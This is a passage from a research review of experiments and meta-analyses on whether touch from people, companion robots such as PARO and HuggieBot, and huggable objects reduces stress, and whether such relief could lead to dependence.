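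A hug and a hand on the heart may still work differently. PsyPost reports the idea that touch from another person brings a feeling of support and belonging, while self-touch may bring a sense of safety and mindful attention. So the experiment does not rule out that the other person's company contributes to the benefit of a hug. Part of the benefit of self-touch may also come from the pause rather than the touch, because someone with a hand on their heart gets a quiet moment that someone folding a paper plane does not.

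If a robot's hug worked mainly like self-touch, that would be mildly reassuring about dependence, because an owner whose robot broke down could always use self-touch instead. But she might not think to do so, and if she had learned to reach for the robot, she could miss it badly even though another source of comfort would lower her cortisol just as well.

### Pooling the experiments

A single experiment with 20 people in each group can easily mislead. *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis … of touch interventions* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 137 studies that compared touch with no touch, and reviewed another 75 that did not fit the statistical analysis. Together, the studies dated from 1965 to 2022 and included 12,966 people. Most of the touch was massage for adults or kangaroo care for newborns, in which a parent holds the baby against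 bare skin.

To put blood pressure, pain and anxiety on one scale, the meta-analysis uses a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average benefit in the touch group − average benefit in the control group) / standard deviation

J = 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1)

The standard deviation measures how much people within the groups differ. J corrects for small samples, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 20 people in each group, J is about 0.98, so it barely changes g. Across 85 studies of adults and children, g was 0.52, which psychologists consider a medium effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received touch did better than about 70% of the people who did not.

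The 85 studies often measured several outcomes each, so they supplied 469 effects. Effects from the same group of people are not independent, because a participant who feels less anxious will probably report a better mood too. Packheiser and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.6 between such effects, then repeated the analysis with values from 0 to 0.8 and reached the same conclusions.

The table gives the results most relevant to companion machines. Physical outcomes include cortisol, heart rate and pain, and mental outcomes include anxiety, depression and mood. All rows except the second refer to the analysis of adults and children.

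| Touch and outcome | g (95% confidence interval) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| All touch, adults and children | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.63) | 469 |
| All touch, newborns | 0.56 (0.41 to 0.71) | 174 |
| Pain | 0.69 (0.48 to 0.89) | 67 |
| Anxiety at that moment | 0.64 (0.44 to 0.84) | 78 |
| Cortisol | 0.53 (0.33 to 0.72) | 31 |
| Heart rate | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.46) | 31 |
| Massage | 0.53 (0.39 to 0.67) | 351 |
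| Other kinds of touch | 0.51 (0.27 to 0.75) | 118 |
| Familiar person | 0.51 (0.29 to 0.73) | 56 |
| Unfamiliar person | 0.50 (0.38 to 0.61) | 407 |
| Person, physical outcomes | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.64) | 232 |
| Robot or object, physical outcomes | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.88) | 13 |
| Person, mental outcomes | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.73) | 193 |
| Robot or object, mental outcomes | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49) | 29 |

The true average effect is probably smaller than 0.52. In the supplement to the meta-analysis, Packheiser and Hartmann (2023) calculate that the median study of adults and children had only a 32% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An experiment with about 18 people per group has roughly that chance, and raising it to 80% would take about 60 per group. When studies are this small, only the larger estimates reach statistical significance, and journals have tended to publish those. As expected,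 the smaller studies in the meta-analysis found larger effects.

Packheiser and colleagues argue that this bias is probably less severe than usual because most of the studies reported many outcomes, of which only one or two were significant. The meta-analysis therefore includes many nonsignificant results. This is a fair point, but it doesn't address unpublished studies that found nothing.

Participants also knew whether someone was touching them, so those who expected a massage to help may have reported that it did. Packheiser and colleagues compared touch with an active alternative, such as relaxation therapy, where they had a choice, but they accept that they cannot rule out a placebo effect. Such an effect would probably influence mood questionnaires more than cortisol levels.

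The pooled estimate includes the experiments by Ditzen, Berretz, Dreisörner and Grewen, so it cannot independently confirm their findings. It excludes Coan's 2006 hand-holding experiment because the meta-analysis left out studies of brain responses, which are not health outcomes.

### More sessions and longer sessions

In the median study of adults, people received four 20-minute sessions, a little over two days apart. Studies with more sessions found larger benefits, by about 0.02 for each additional session. The trend was clearest for pain, depression and a general tendency to be anxious. But it comes from comparing different studies, and people in the studies with more sessions may also have had more room to improve.

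The evidence doesn't rule out that people get used to touch, so it doesn't show that a robot's hug would go on rewarding its owner indefinitely. A patient's depression can lift over ten massages even if each one feels a bit less rewarding than the one before.

Longer sessions did not help more. For cortisol and heart rate, longer touch went with slightly smaller benefits, perhaps because the stress systems get used to the stimulation or because stroking becomes less pleasant over time. Very few studies used touch that lasted under five minutes, so the 20-second hugs in the Berretz and Dreisörner studies are unusual. These hugs are also closer than a 20-minute massage to what people do with companion robots.

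The direction of touch might also matter. In nearly all the studies, one person gave the touch and another received it, and this helped more than mutual touch did. Packheiser and colleagues had planned to compare giving touch with receiving it, but none of the studies had looked at giving touch by itself. The owner of a PARO or LOVOT does most of the stroking, whereas most of the evidence on people concerns receiving touch.

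### Does it matter who does the touching?

For adults, touch from a partner, relative or friend helped about as much as touch from a stranger, who was usually a health professional or the experimenter (estimates of 0.51 and 0.50). This seems to conflict with Coan's finding that a husband's hand helped more than a stranger's.

One reason for the difference may be that familiar people tend to be less skilled at the touch being studied. A massage therapist knows how to give a massage and a husband may not, which could cancel out the benefit of his familiarity. When Packheiser and colleagues compare familiar and unfamiliar people, they are mostly comparing different studies, with different kinds of touch and different patients, whereas Coan kept the touch the same and changed the person. The outcomes also differ, and trust might affect the brain's response to threat but not back pain.

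The review *Interpersonal touch interventions for patients in intensive care* describes a trial in Iran by Adib-Hajbaghery and colleagues of 90 men in coronary care. Some received a 60-minute whole-body massage from a companion, and others received the same treatment from a trained nurse. Cortisol fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. With groups of this size, the trial could have missed a moderate advantage for the companion.

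Newborns, however, appear to benefit more from a parent's touch than from touch by medical staff. The effect sizes were 0.69 and 0.39, although the difference only just reached significance. Ugurlu and Keltner mention an experiment in which babies lying against their mother's skin cried 82% less while a nurse pricked their heel.

If adults benefit from a skilled stranger's touch, they can get relief without being attached to the person who provides it. Relief is then poor evidence of a selective attachment, whether to a person or a robot. Researchers who find that a robot soothes people should not conclude that those people have begun to love it.

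The evidence on sex differences is limited. Across the pooled studies, the proportion of women made no difference to the overall benefit, but studies with a higher proportion of women found larger reductions in cortisol. This fits the experiment by Berretz and colleagues, which was itself one of the pooled studies. In the median study, 83% of the participants were women, and Packheiser and Hartmann found only seven effects from all-male groups. Nearly all the people doing the touching were also women.

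Berretz and colleagues offer two explanations for the sex difference they saw. One is that women rate affectionate touch as more pleasant than men do, and might release more oxytocin during an embrace. The other is the "tend and befriend" theory, that women might tend to respond to stress by caring for others and seeking company, in which oxytocin also plays a role. But the researchers measured neither oxytocin nor how much people enjoyed the embrace, and they cite another study that found no marked sex difference in oxytocin release under stress. It would be premature to predict from their results that companion robots will soothe women more than men.

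The mental benefits of touch were larger in people with a medical or psychiatric condition (0.63) than in healthy people (0.37). Packheiser and colleagues suggest that patients may long for touch more, since loneliness often accompanies chronic illness. If so, studies of whether relief predicts dependence on a robot need to measure loneliness at the start.

### Robots and objects compared with people

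The meta-analysis also compared human touch with touch from robots and objects, which included people touching the object as well as being touched by it. Announcing the results, Ruhr University Bochum (2024) said that social robots, heavy blankets and body pillows had a demonstrable effect. The estimate is based on 42 effects, 29 mental and 13 physical. The article does not give the number of studies they came from, but the titles of the included studies suggest about a dozen.

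In one of the "robot or object" studies, people touched PARO, and in a few others, robots touched the participants. Several used a huggable cushion that people held during a phone call, and others used vibration patterns or a cushion designed to ease anxiety. None of the titles mentions a blanket. In the phone-call studies, a person talked to the participant through or alongside the object, so participants in the "robot or object" studies were not always without human company.

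For physical outcomes, robots and objects did about as well as people, but 13 effects are too few to settle the question. The confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.88, so the true benefit could be half that of human touch or considerably greater. A reviewer whose comments appear in *Peer Review Information*, published with the article, pointed out that results varied much more for objects than for people and warned against treating one as a simple replacement for the other.

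For mental outcomes, robots and objects helped less than people, by 0.24 on the same scale. This difference is uncertain too. Its P value was 0.022, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up in about one in 45 tests if there were no real difference, and Packheiser and colleagues ran a great many tests. When another reviewer, Ville Harjunen, raised this problem, Packheiser and colleagues replied that correcting for all the tests would have left too little statistical power to find anything. They added a warning to the article that the result could be a false positive.

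If the gap is real, it may be because people draw comfort from knowing that a person is touching them, which no robot can provide, or simply because robots and cushions do not have skin. When Packheiser and colleagues looked only at touch between people, touch on bare skin had a mental benefit of 0.56 and touch through clothing only 0.15. The second figure comes from just 12 effects, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but a person's touch through a sweater may be no more comforting than a robot's. Engineers could close part of the gap with better materials if skin is what matters, but not if people need to know that a person is touching them.

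Some direct evidence suggests that the person matters. Berretz and colleagues cite a study in which people responded more positively, in both behaviour and brain activity, to embracing their partner than to embracing an object. The pooled comparison is less direct, because it compares studies of massages by trained staff with separate studies of cushions and vibrations. To compare a robot with a person properly, researchers would randomly assign the same kind of participants to receive the same kind of hug from one or the other.

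These figures make it plausible that a machine's touch can relieve stress. The smaller mental benefit also suggests that people who rely on a robot for comfort would, on average, get somewhat less from it than from a person. But they could still become dependent on the robot if it is available when no person is, such as at three in the morning.

### Relief today and dependence later

None of these experiments was designed to test whether people became dependent on the touch. Packheiser and Hartmann list every outcome they extracted for adults, from nausea to muscle strength, and the list includes nothing on attachment, separation distress or emotional dependence. The closest outcome to a measure of relationships is "social function", with three effects.

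The meta-analysis also could not have revealed delayed effects, because it used only measurements made close to the time of touch. Packheiser and colleagues excluded later follow-ups because other influences might have affected people in the meantime. That is sensible for estimating the benefit of a massage, but the weeks after the massages stop matter more for studying dependence. If a patient slept better during a course of massage but worse than before once it ended, the meta-analysis would include only the improvement.

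The pooled analysis included only studies that gave touch to some participants and withheld it from others, so it cannot show how much relief any one person got. Even if the studies had included a questionnaire about dependence a year later, the analysis could not have tested whether people who got more relief became more dependent. Coan's design avoids this problem by testing each participant both with and without touch.

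A modest extension of existing trials, in which the median course of touch lasted about a week, could test for dependence. Researchers could measure each person's sleep, distress and stress response before the first session, on a day with touch, on a day without it, and for several weeks after the last session. If the people who had gained most from the touch then slept worse than they had at the start, or could no longer settle without it, that would be early evidence that people can come to depend on touch that soothes them.

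## Touch between people in daily life and over years

Most laboratory experiments on touch are too short for anyone to come to depend on it. Couples who hug every evening have had time to become dependent, and researchers have followed people's everyday touch for days, months and years. If regular comfort made people less able to cope alone, those used to it should do unusually badly when they have to go without it. Hardly any studies have tested this directly, so the evidence has to come from studies designed to measure something else.

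### Hugs from one day to the next

Murphy, Janicki-Deverts and Cohen (2018), in *Receiving a hug is associated with the attenuation of negative mood*, analysed telephone interviews conducted with 404 healthy adults from the Pittsburgh area on 14 evenings in a row. Interviewers asked whether anyone had hugged them since the previous evening, whether they had had a conflict with anyone, and how they had felt that day. On average, people reported a hug on about nine of the 14 days and a conflict on about two.

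On days with conflict, people's bad mood was 1.62 standard deviations higher if they weren't hugged and 1.17 higher if they were, so the increase was a little over a quarter smaller with a hug. When people were hugged on the day of a conflict, their bad mood was also 0.30 standard deviations lower the next day, but their good mood was no higher. On days without conflict, bad mood was almost the same with or without a hug. The pattern was similar for men and women, and for people with and without a spouse or live-in partner.

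Because the analysis compares each person's days with one another, a tendency for cheerful people to get more hugs is unlikely to explain the result. Events on a particular day still could. Murphy and colleagues did not know who gave the hug, whether it came before or after the conflict, or how bad the conflict was. Couples may, for example, be more likely to hug after bickering about the dishes than after a serious fight.

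Participants' moods may also have differed because missing an expected hug hurt, not because getting one helped, and this possibility bears directly on dependence. Participants reported a hug on 72% of the days with conflict, so for many of them a conflict without a hug was unusual. Comparing people who usually get hugs with people who rarely do, on days when neither group got one, could help distinguish the two explanations, but Murphy and colleagues do not report this comparison.

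Romney, Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Hugs and Cortisol Awakening Response the Next Day*, measured cortisol, which normally climbs steeply in the first half hour after waking, perhaps to prepare the body for the day. They texted 104 first-year students in California five times a day for three days to ask about hugs, and the students collected their own saliva on two mornings. The morning climb was smaller after days when hugs were a larger part of a student's social life than usual. Hugs accounted for about 11% of the variation between a student's mornings.

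That figure is somewhat doubtful because each student contributed only two mornings, and the simple correlations between hugs and the next morning's cortisol were not significant. The students were also in their second full week of classes, so a day with many hugs may just have been a day when making friends went well. Students who hugged more on average did not have a smaller morning rise in cortisol, so there is no sign in this study that the benefit builds up with frequent hugging.

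### Weeks and years of touch

A four-week experiment with married couples comes closer to testing the effects of regular touch. *Long-term metabolic and cardiovascular health benefits from romantic partner touch* (Navyte, Gillmeister and Kumari, 2026) describes how some couples learned to touch each other regularly on the neck, shoulders and hands, while a control group only monitored themselves. The couples who practised touch ended up with lower levels of a salivary enzyme that rises with stress, and the husbands had lower blood pressure. Because the couples were randomly assigned, touch is a credible cause of these differences. The experiment could also have tested for dependence if the researchers had then asked the couples to stop.

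Navyte and colleagues studied 787 older Americans with an average age of 73. In 2005–06 these people told interviewers how often they hugged, kissed or caressed their partner, and how often they had close physical contact with other adults. The researchers sorted the answers into four levels, from never to several times a week or more, and related them to health measurements from 2010–11.

Each step up in touch with a partner was associated with a cardiovascular score, based on blood pressure, that was 0.14 standard deviations better five years later. If systolic pressure in people of this age has a standard deviation of around 20 mmHg, that is a little under 3 mmHg. A metabolic score was 0.08 standard deviations better, mostly because of lower body mass index. Partner touch did not predict a third score, which combined pulse with an adrenal hormone. Touch with friends, relatives and neighbours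 predicted none of the three.

These associations held when the analysis accounted for earlier health, sexual touch and how happy people were with their relationship. Earlier health did not predict later touch, which makes it less likely that healthy couples just touch more. But the analysis did not include exercise, and couples who touch often may also take more walks together. It also left out about two-thirds of the people who took part in both rounds because their measurements were incomplete, and only 553 of the remaining 787 had a partner at the start.

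The results suggest that years of affectionate touch do not wear the body down. They are weaker evidence about coping alone, because Navyte and colleagues did not separately analyse the most informative group, people who lost their partner between the two rounds.

In the experiment with the longest follow-up, which Ugurlu and Keltner cite, premature infants received either skin-to-skin contact with their caregivers or standard care. Ten years later, the children who had received skin-to-skin contact still had smaller cortisol responses to stress. Early comfort seems to have left them better able to handle stress. However, the result may not carry over to someone who starts hugging a robot at 70, because an infant's stress system is still developing.

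### The dependency paradox

Brooke Feeney hypothesized that people become more self-sufficient when a partner accepts their need for support. Hers is the only hypothesis in this field that directly addresses coping alone. She tested it in two studies of couples in *The dependency paradox in close relationships*, measuring acceptance of dependence by asking both partners about it and by observing how they treated each other in the laboratory.

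The blog post *The Dependency Paradox* (2013) describes the first of two measures of independence, which was how people behaved during a puzzle task. One partner worked on puzzles alone in a room and received instant messages with hints and even solutions. The messages seemed to come from the other partner, but an experimenter wrote them. People whose partners were more accepting of dependence solved more puzzles by themselves and were more likely to turn down the hints.

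The second was progress toward a personal goal that people wanted to achieve on their own. Feeney contacted the couples again after six months. *The importance of relational support for attachment and exploration needs* (Feeney and Collins, 2019) reports that people whose partners had been available to them during a discussion of the goal were more likely to have achieved it and had become more independent.

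The puzzle task does not show whether a partner's acceptance leads to independence or the reverse. Feeney controlled the messages, but she could not assign anyone an accepting partner. It is easy to be relaxed about a partner's needs when the partner is capable and rarely asks for anything, so independence may also produce acceptance. The six-month follow-up helps establish the order, but capable people would be expected to reach more of their goals anyway. The findings about hints also may not apply to comfort, since someone can refuse help with a puzzle and still be unable to fall asleep without a hug. In neither study did people have to manage without their partner permanently.

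Later studies support parts of the hypothesis and qualify others. In one laboratory study that Feeney and Collins review, people tried an unfamiliar task with their spouse nearby. Those whose spouses were encouraging and available persisted longer and performed better. When spouses took over or gave unneeded advice, people's performance and self-esteem suffered. The benefit therefore seems to depend on whether the support responds to what the person needs.

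*Social support is a balancing act* (Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues, 2022) followed 326 newlyweds for a year and measured their attachment anxiety, which is worry that a partner will leave or not respond when needed. People who felt that their spouse supported their personal goals became less anxious over the year, but only if they also felt that their spouse reassured them. This pattern was strongest in people who were more anxious at the start. Lower anxiety does not necessarily mean less dependence, and the study measured both kinds of support as participants perceived them. Still, it suggests that a partner's encouragement to go out and do things works better when the partner also offers comfort.

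Feeney and Collins report an experiment in which people entered a frightening virtual world where their romantic partner seemed either attentive or inattentive. People with an attentive partner were less anxious, and in a later task they moved physically closer to the partner. Comfort can thus draw people toward whoever provides it, as the theory of relief learning predicts. This is compatible with comfort also helping people pursue goals elsewhere, because someone can move closer to a helpful person and still be able to manage without them.

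### Touch and the feeling of security

The studies of the dependency paradox concern support in general, and touch may contribute by making people feel secure. Brittany Jakubiak and Feeney tested this in the two experiments in *A Sense of Security*. In the first, words related to security came to mind more easily in a memory task for participants who imagined someone close touching them. In the second, participants whose romantic partner touched them reported feeling more secure than those who received no touch. The results did not depend on whether the person was a partner or a close friend, or on why participants thought the touch was given.

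The reason for the touch made no difference in these experiments, which is relevant to robots because a robot has no affectionate motive for a hug. But every participant thought of, or felt, the touch of someone who already cared about them, so the results do not show that touch would produce security without such a relationship. The experiments also measured security only at the time, and it may fade by the evening.

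Jakubiak and Feeney (2016), in *Keep in touch*, asked whether imagined touch could help people face stress and challenges when their partner was not there. According to Ugurlu and Keltner, imagining a supportive touch made a task in front of judges less stressful, and it worked better than imagining supportive words. Other experiments had similar results. For example, people felt less pain while looking at a photograph of a supportive partner.

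If people can comfort themselves by remembering a touch, regular touch could make them less reliant on having someone physically present. A woman who has had thousands of hugs from her husband could calm herself by remembering them in a hospital waiting room without him. It is an open question whether a LOVOT owner could do the same with memories of her robot. The answer matters because an owner who can calm down by thinking about the robot needs it less than one who has to go home and hold it.

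### Going without touch

Navyte and colleagues review research in which people who get little touch tend to report more stress, anxiety, depression and loneliness, and to long for touch more. According to *Vicarious Touch*, restrictions on touch, such as those during the COVID-19 pandemic, have worsened anxiety, loneliness and well-being. However, lockdowns also took away company, routine and sometimes income, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the lack of touch. The University of Waterloo's *Spotlight on Research* describes a study during the pandemic in which people who had more affectionate touch reported less stress and more happiness, and had lower cortisol.

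Longing for touch differs from depending on a partner. A widower who misses being held might feel better after a hug from his daughter, a massage or perhaps a warm robot, in which case he lacks something that many sources could provide. But if only his late wife's touch would help, he has the selective tie described in attachment theory. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using questionnaires that measure how much someone misses touch.

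Older people are especially likely to be in the widower's position. They tend to rate touch as more pleasant than younger adults do, yet more of them live alone and have few people around to provide it. A robot could therefore give them real relief, but an owner with no other source of touch would also lose the most if it stopped working.

### Separation and bereavement

Distress at losing a partner does not in itself show that the relationship made anyone less capable. Widowed people have a higher risk of death in the months after their loss than married people of the same age, which epidemiologists call the widowhood effect. The loss of daily touch could contribute to it, as could grief, poverty, a shared way of life, or having nobody to notice a worsening illness. Hofer proposed comparing bereaved people who had lived with the person who died with those who had not, which would help isolate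 the effect of everyday contact.

People differ in how they react to shorter separations. In experiments that Feeney and Collins review, insecure people's hearts and blood vessels reacted more strongly to a stressful situation when they were separated from their partner. Secure people reacted about the same with or without their partner, perhaps because they could count on the partner even from another room. In another study, however, insecure people's bodies reacted more when the partner was present, and Feeney and Collins suggest that they may have been worried about rejection as well as about the task. A strong reaction to a partner's absence may therefore reflect insecurity more than how soothing the partner is.

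Losing a partner should also be harder for people who have nobody else to turn to. Wahring, Simpson and Van Lange (2026), in *Romantic Relationships Matter More to Men than to Women*, link the greater importance of these relationships for men to emotional support, breakups and health. Commentators on the article dispute the explanation, and some would explain the difference by attachment instead of gender. Either way, how hard a loss is depends partly on who else a person can turn to, so researchers comparing owners' distress when their robots break down would need to ask about the owners' friends.

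### People who want less touch

Some people do not welcome touch, which average results can obscure. People high in attachment avoidance, or discomfort with closeness and with relying on others, tend to want less touch, but it is less clear that they benefit less from it. In a study of couples described in PsyPost's *Daily physical touch from a romantic partner enhances well-being* (2020), avoidant people wanted less touch but gained as much from it as others did, while anxiously attached people gained the most. In pain research, however, gentle stroking has helped avoidant people less. Couples at home choose when to touch, whereas an experimenter decides in the laboratory, so avoidant people may benefit mainly from touch they can refuse.

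The finding about anxious people matters more for predicting dependence. The systematic review *Problematic Love Behaviors and Correlated Factors* links emotional dependence on a partner to separation anxiety and fear of loneliness, and in some studies to anxious attachment. Attachment anxiety, like loneliness, could therefore explain a correlation between relief and dependence even if touch doesn't cause the dependence, so studies of companion robots should measure it before participants receive a robot.

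Autistic people often experience touch differently. Some find a light stroke unpleasant but like firm pressure. The American animal scientist Temple Grandin, who is autistic, craved pressure as a child but found people's hugs overwhelming. She later built a "squeeze machine" with padded boards that press on the body as hard as the user chooses. Some people may likewise prefer a machine's hug because they control it.

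For survivors of physical or sexual abuse, touch can be a reminder of danger, so a hug that calms one person may frighten another. The review that reports this also links childhood trauma to emotional dependence on a partner. Someone with such a history might avoid human touch, find a robot's touch safe and have few alternatives to it. People who dislike touch are unlikely to volunteer for studies of hugging, so the published averages probably don't describe them well.

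### A partner who also has needs

Studies of human relationships give little reason to treat ordinary reliance as a problem. People who turn to a responsive partner when upset seem, if anything, more likely to pursue their own goals, and nothing in the studies of everyday touch suggests that hugs weaken people. A LOVOT owner who hugs the robot after an argument and then phones her sister is relying on it in much the same way.

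But a partner can't always provide comfort. He has bad days of his own, falls asleep, and gets tired of hearing about the same colleague. His wife then has to calm herself down, wait or call a friend, which gives her practice in other ways of coping. She also has to comfort him. Feeney and Nancy Collins recommend this kind of give and take, and a Carnegie Mellon University summary of their work lists returning support and not overtaxing other people among the habits that help relationships work. *Theoretical Boundary Conditions of Partner Buffering in Romantic Relationships* warns that some people want their partner to soothe them continually and aren't motivated to develop their own coping skills. A human partner will probably object to this eventually, but there is no reason to expect that from a product that is always available.

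In *Fostering Attachment Security*, situations where partners depended on each other seemed to make people more anxious, although shared interests made them more secure over time. A robot that cannot reject its owner might spare an insecure person some of this anxiety.

The human studies don't show which of these possibilities is correct, because all the partners in them had needs and limits. Jakubiak and colleagues found that reassurance and encouragement together did what encouragement alone did not. A robot that only offers hugs provides at most part of this combination. Researchers could test whether that is enough by asking new owners to name a goal, as Feeney did, and checking six months later how many had reached it on their own.

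## Laboratory experiments with robots, animals and objects

A robot must be able to soothe people before they can depend on it for comfort. The pooled estimate for robots and objects made it plausible that robots can do this, but it combined experiments as different as stroking a robot seal and hugging a cushion during a phone call. The results of individual experiments differ depending on who does the touching, what the comparison group does, and whether researchers measure feelings or physical responses. Almost all of the experiments tested people in a single session.

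### When the robot does the touching

Several experiments use Nao, a plastic humanoid robot just under 60 centimetres tall. *Affective and Behavioral Responses to Robot-Initiated Social Touch*, published in 2017, tested whether its touch could comfort people during frightening films. Thirty-nine adults each watched almost 27 minutes of horror from a couch, with Nao on the armrest. At eight set moments, a hidden experimenter made the robot say calming words, such as "Luckily, it's just a movie". With 20 participants, it also rested a hand on their shoulder for 10 to 40 seconds. With the other 19, it moved its arms and head without touching them.

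Touch made no detectable difference to cortisol, heart rate, breathing, sweating, mood or how frightening people found the films. People the robot touched did not feel closer or more attached to it either.

The researchers suggest several reasons. Nao's hand was at room temperature, about 20°C, and rested on the shoulder without stroking it, so it may have done little to stimulate C-tactile fibres. The experiment could also have missed a real effect. The films made people sweat and worsened their mood but did not reliably raise cortisol or heart rate, so touch had little to reduce on those two measures. The researchers considered their sample large enough, but an experiment with groups of about 20 would miss a medium-sized effect more than half the time.

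The same group ran a follow-up in 2019 with 67 people. Before the films, about half chatted and played games with the robot to get to know it. The others did the same with the experimenter while the robot sat nearby. Eckstein and colleagues report that heart rate fell in people the robot touched and rose in those it did not touch, while the other bodily measures and mood did not differ. People the robot touched also felt somewhat more intimacy with it.

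Eckstein and colleagues suggest that touch worked this time because participants already knew the robot. The follow-up gives this idea little support, since touch had about the same effect whether or not people had played with the robot beforehand. But everyone had at least had time to get used to seeing it, which may have been enough. The difference appeared in one of four bodily measures, so it may also have arisen by chance.

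Touch from a robot may affect people in ways other than calming them. Science Focus' *Future counsellor robots could comfort humans with a simple pat* describes an experiment in which the robot Nao patted some students' hands during a conversation. These students reported feeling better afterwards than students it had not touched, and they were more interested in a course it had recommended. The students were only having a conversation, so the result concerns mood and persuasion, not social buffering.

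People may also dislike being comforted by a machine. In an experiment that Eckstein and colleagues review, a robotic nurse wiped people's arms, telling some that it was cleaning and others that everything would be all right. Ten of the 28 people who heard the comforting words would have preferred no touch, compared with one of those who heard that it was cleaning.

A hug involves more contact than a hand on the shoulder. Block (2021), in *HuggieBot*, put people through an adapted Trier test and then gave them one of five experiences:

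- a hug from a friendly woman they did not know
- a hug from the same woman while she imitated the robot
- a hug from HuggieBot, a soft, heated robot about as tall as a person
- a "passive" hug, in which HuggieBot's arms stopped before they touched the person
- no hug

The woman was a professional actress as tall as the robot. She wore the same purple robe and grey sweatshirt, with padding around her waist to match its shape. To imitate the robot, she also wore its grey mittens and a face shield, avoided eye contact and closed her arms at its speed. Comparing her two hugs shows what natural human behaviour adds, while comparing the robot's two hugs shows what its embrace adds beyond the effects of its presence, its warmth and the act of hugging it.

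Block monitored heart rate throughout the three and a half hours and took saliva seven times to measure cortisol and oxytocin. She predicted that the natural human hug would help most, that the robot's embrace would help more than its passive hug, and that people would prefer the robot to the woman who imitated it because a robot does not judge them. She concluded cautiously that HuggieBot can have a positive effect on the body and that hugging it is "somewhat comparable" to hugging a person. Her colleague Katherine Kuchenbecker was more definite, telling the German technology site heise that the robot's hugs clearly lower stress. In the same article, Block compares HuggieBot to a friendly stranger, not to a friend or partner.

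Stress falls after a Trier test even without any intervention, so only a comparison with participants who got no hug can show whether the robot's hug helped. All participants also hugged HuggieBot about 35 minutes after the stressful experience. Because every group got this later hug, any improvement after it could simply be recovery.

Unlike Block's experiment, a newer one includes touch from someone the person knows. The University of Twente's *hold tight how human and robotic touch shape our fear response* describes how visitors to a Dutch music festival in 2025 watched a horror film while holding a companion's hand, holding a stranger's hand, cuddling a robot or touching nobody. Early analyses suggest a link between touch and how stressed people felt, but the researchers have not yet reported how cuddling the robot compared with holding either person's hand.

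### Holding a robot under stress

People touch PARO; the robot does not stroke them. *Evaluating the Role of a Socially Assistive Robot in Children's Mental Health* (Kitt, Crossman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot that children could stroke would buffer their stress. Seventy children aged 7 to 10 took a children's version of the Trier test, in which they made up the end of a story and did mental arithmetic in front of two judges. Thirty-six of them had PARO as a "buddy" that they could hold and play with throughout, and the other 34 had no robot.

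PARO did not buffer the children's stress. Changes in bad mood did not differ between the groups, nor did changes in how pleased, excited or in control the children felt. On a scale from 5 to 25, good mood fell by 3.3 points in the children with PARO and by 0.1 in the others. But the children with PARO had started about three points higher, before they met the robot, and the difference was no longer significant once Kitt and colleagues adjusted for this.

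Kitt and colleagues also used video to time how long each child touched or looked at PARO. Neither measure was related to how the child's feelings changed, so a child can seek a robot's company without getting more relief from it. Children whose parents described them as more socially anxious were friendlier toward the robot.

This null result is weaker than it looks, because the test hardly upset the children. To protect them, the judges smiled and encouraged them, unlike the judges in the adult version. Bad mood rose by only about half a point in either group, which left almost nothing for PARO to reduce. The analysis also excluded seven children who refused part of the test or showed signs of stress that led the experimenters to cut it short. Some of these children may have needed comfort most. Kitt and colleagues did not measure cortisol, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect on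 the body.

The same team had found a different result in 2018, when children played with PARO after a stressful task instead of during it. Their good mood improved more than that of children who were given a switched-off PARO or who just waited. Bad mood, anxiety and cortisol did not change. PARO seems to have cheered the children up without reducing their stress. The distinction matters for the opioid account, which treats contact that people seek for pleasure as less risky than contact they seek for relief.

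Eckstein and colleagues describe a small experiment with older people in a care home. Fourteen residents spent ten minutes with the robot PARO, and their blood pressure and heart rate fell compared with those of seven residents who did not. Five minutes after the robot had gone, one of the two blood pressure readings had risen again, so the effect, if real, may last little longer than the contact.

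In two recent field studies, Van Minkelen and Konijn had people do a stressful task and then meet an autonomous humanoid robot that offered them comfort. Perceived stress fell afterwards but heart rate did not, whichever version of the robot people met. The studies had no comparison without a robot, so stress could have fallen simply because the task had ended. People who were more receptive to touch reported a stronger bond with the robot. Studies of whether relief predicts dependence should therefore measure receptivity to touch at the start, along with loneliness and attachment anxiety.

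Felt relief may matter more than heart rate for predicting dependence, because people learn from the relief they feel. But people may report feeling better to please the researcher, which is a reason to trust heart rate over self-reports.

### Hugging a cushion while someone talks

Hugvie is a cushion shaped like a simplified human body, with a pocket for a mobile phone. People hug it during a call, so the other person's voice comes from something they are holding. In 2013 Sumioka and colleagues had 18 women, with an average age of 64, talk to a stranger for 15 minutes. Nine used Hugvie and nine used only a phone. According to Eckstein and colleagues, the women who had hugged the cushion had lower cortisol afterwards, but they did not report feeling calmer or in a better mood.

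*Intimacy in Phone Conversations* reports the reverse in a later experiment with 29 older people in Denmark. Anxiety fell in the people who hugged the cushion but not reliably in those who used only a phone, and there was no effect on cortisol. The researchers suspect that the session was too short for cortisol to change, but this is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, which came from a 15-minute call.

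*A huggable device can reduce the stress of calling an unfamiliar person* describes a third experiment, with autistic young adults. Those who used the Hugvie cushion had more self-confidence and lower cortisol than those who used only a phone. Their cortisol was lower in every sample, even those taken before the call, so either the cushion was already calming them while they waited or the two groups differed from the start.

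The participants in these experiments talked to a human, but the same design could test whether touch adds anything to talking with an AI, since both groups had the same kind of conversation and only one had something to hug. The results suggest that a huggable body may make a single conversation a little less stressful, though the 2013 experiment had only nine women in each group, so its result could easily be a fluke. None of the experiments tested whether people became more dependent on the person they were talking to or on the cushion. They also compared Hugvie with a bare phone, so an ordinary pillow on the lap might have worked just as well.

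### Relief and the wish to meet the robot again

Pain experiments come closest to linking relief with wanting more of it. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* (Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek, 2020) describes an experiment in which 83 healthy young adults had a small heated plate strapped to one forearm. The experimenters first found the temperatures that each person rated as mildly and strongly painful. They then tested 63 people three times: without PARO, with PARO moving and calling nearby, and while the person touched PARO with the other hand. The other 20 people, a control group, also had three tests but never met the robot.

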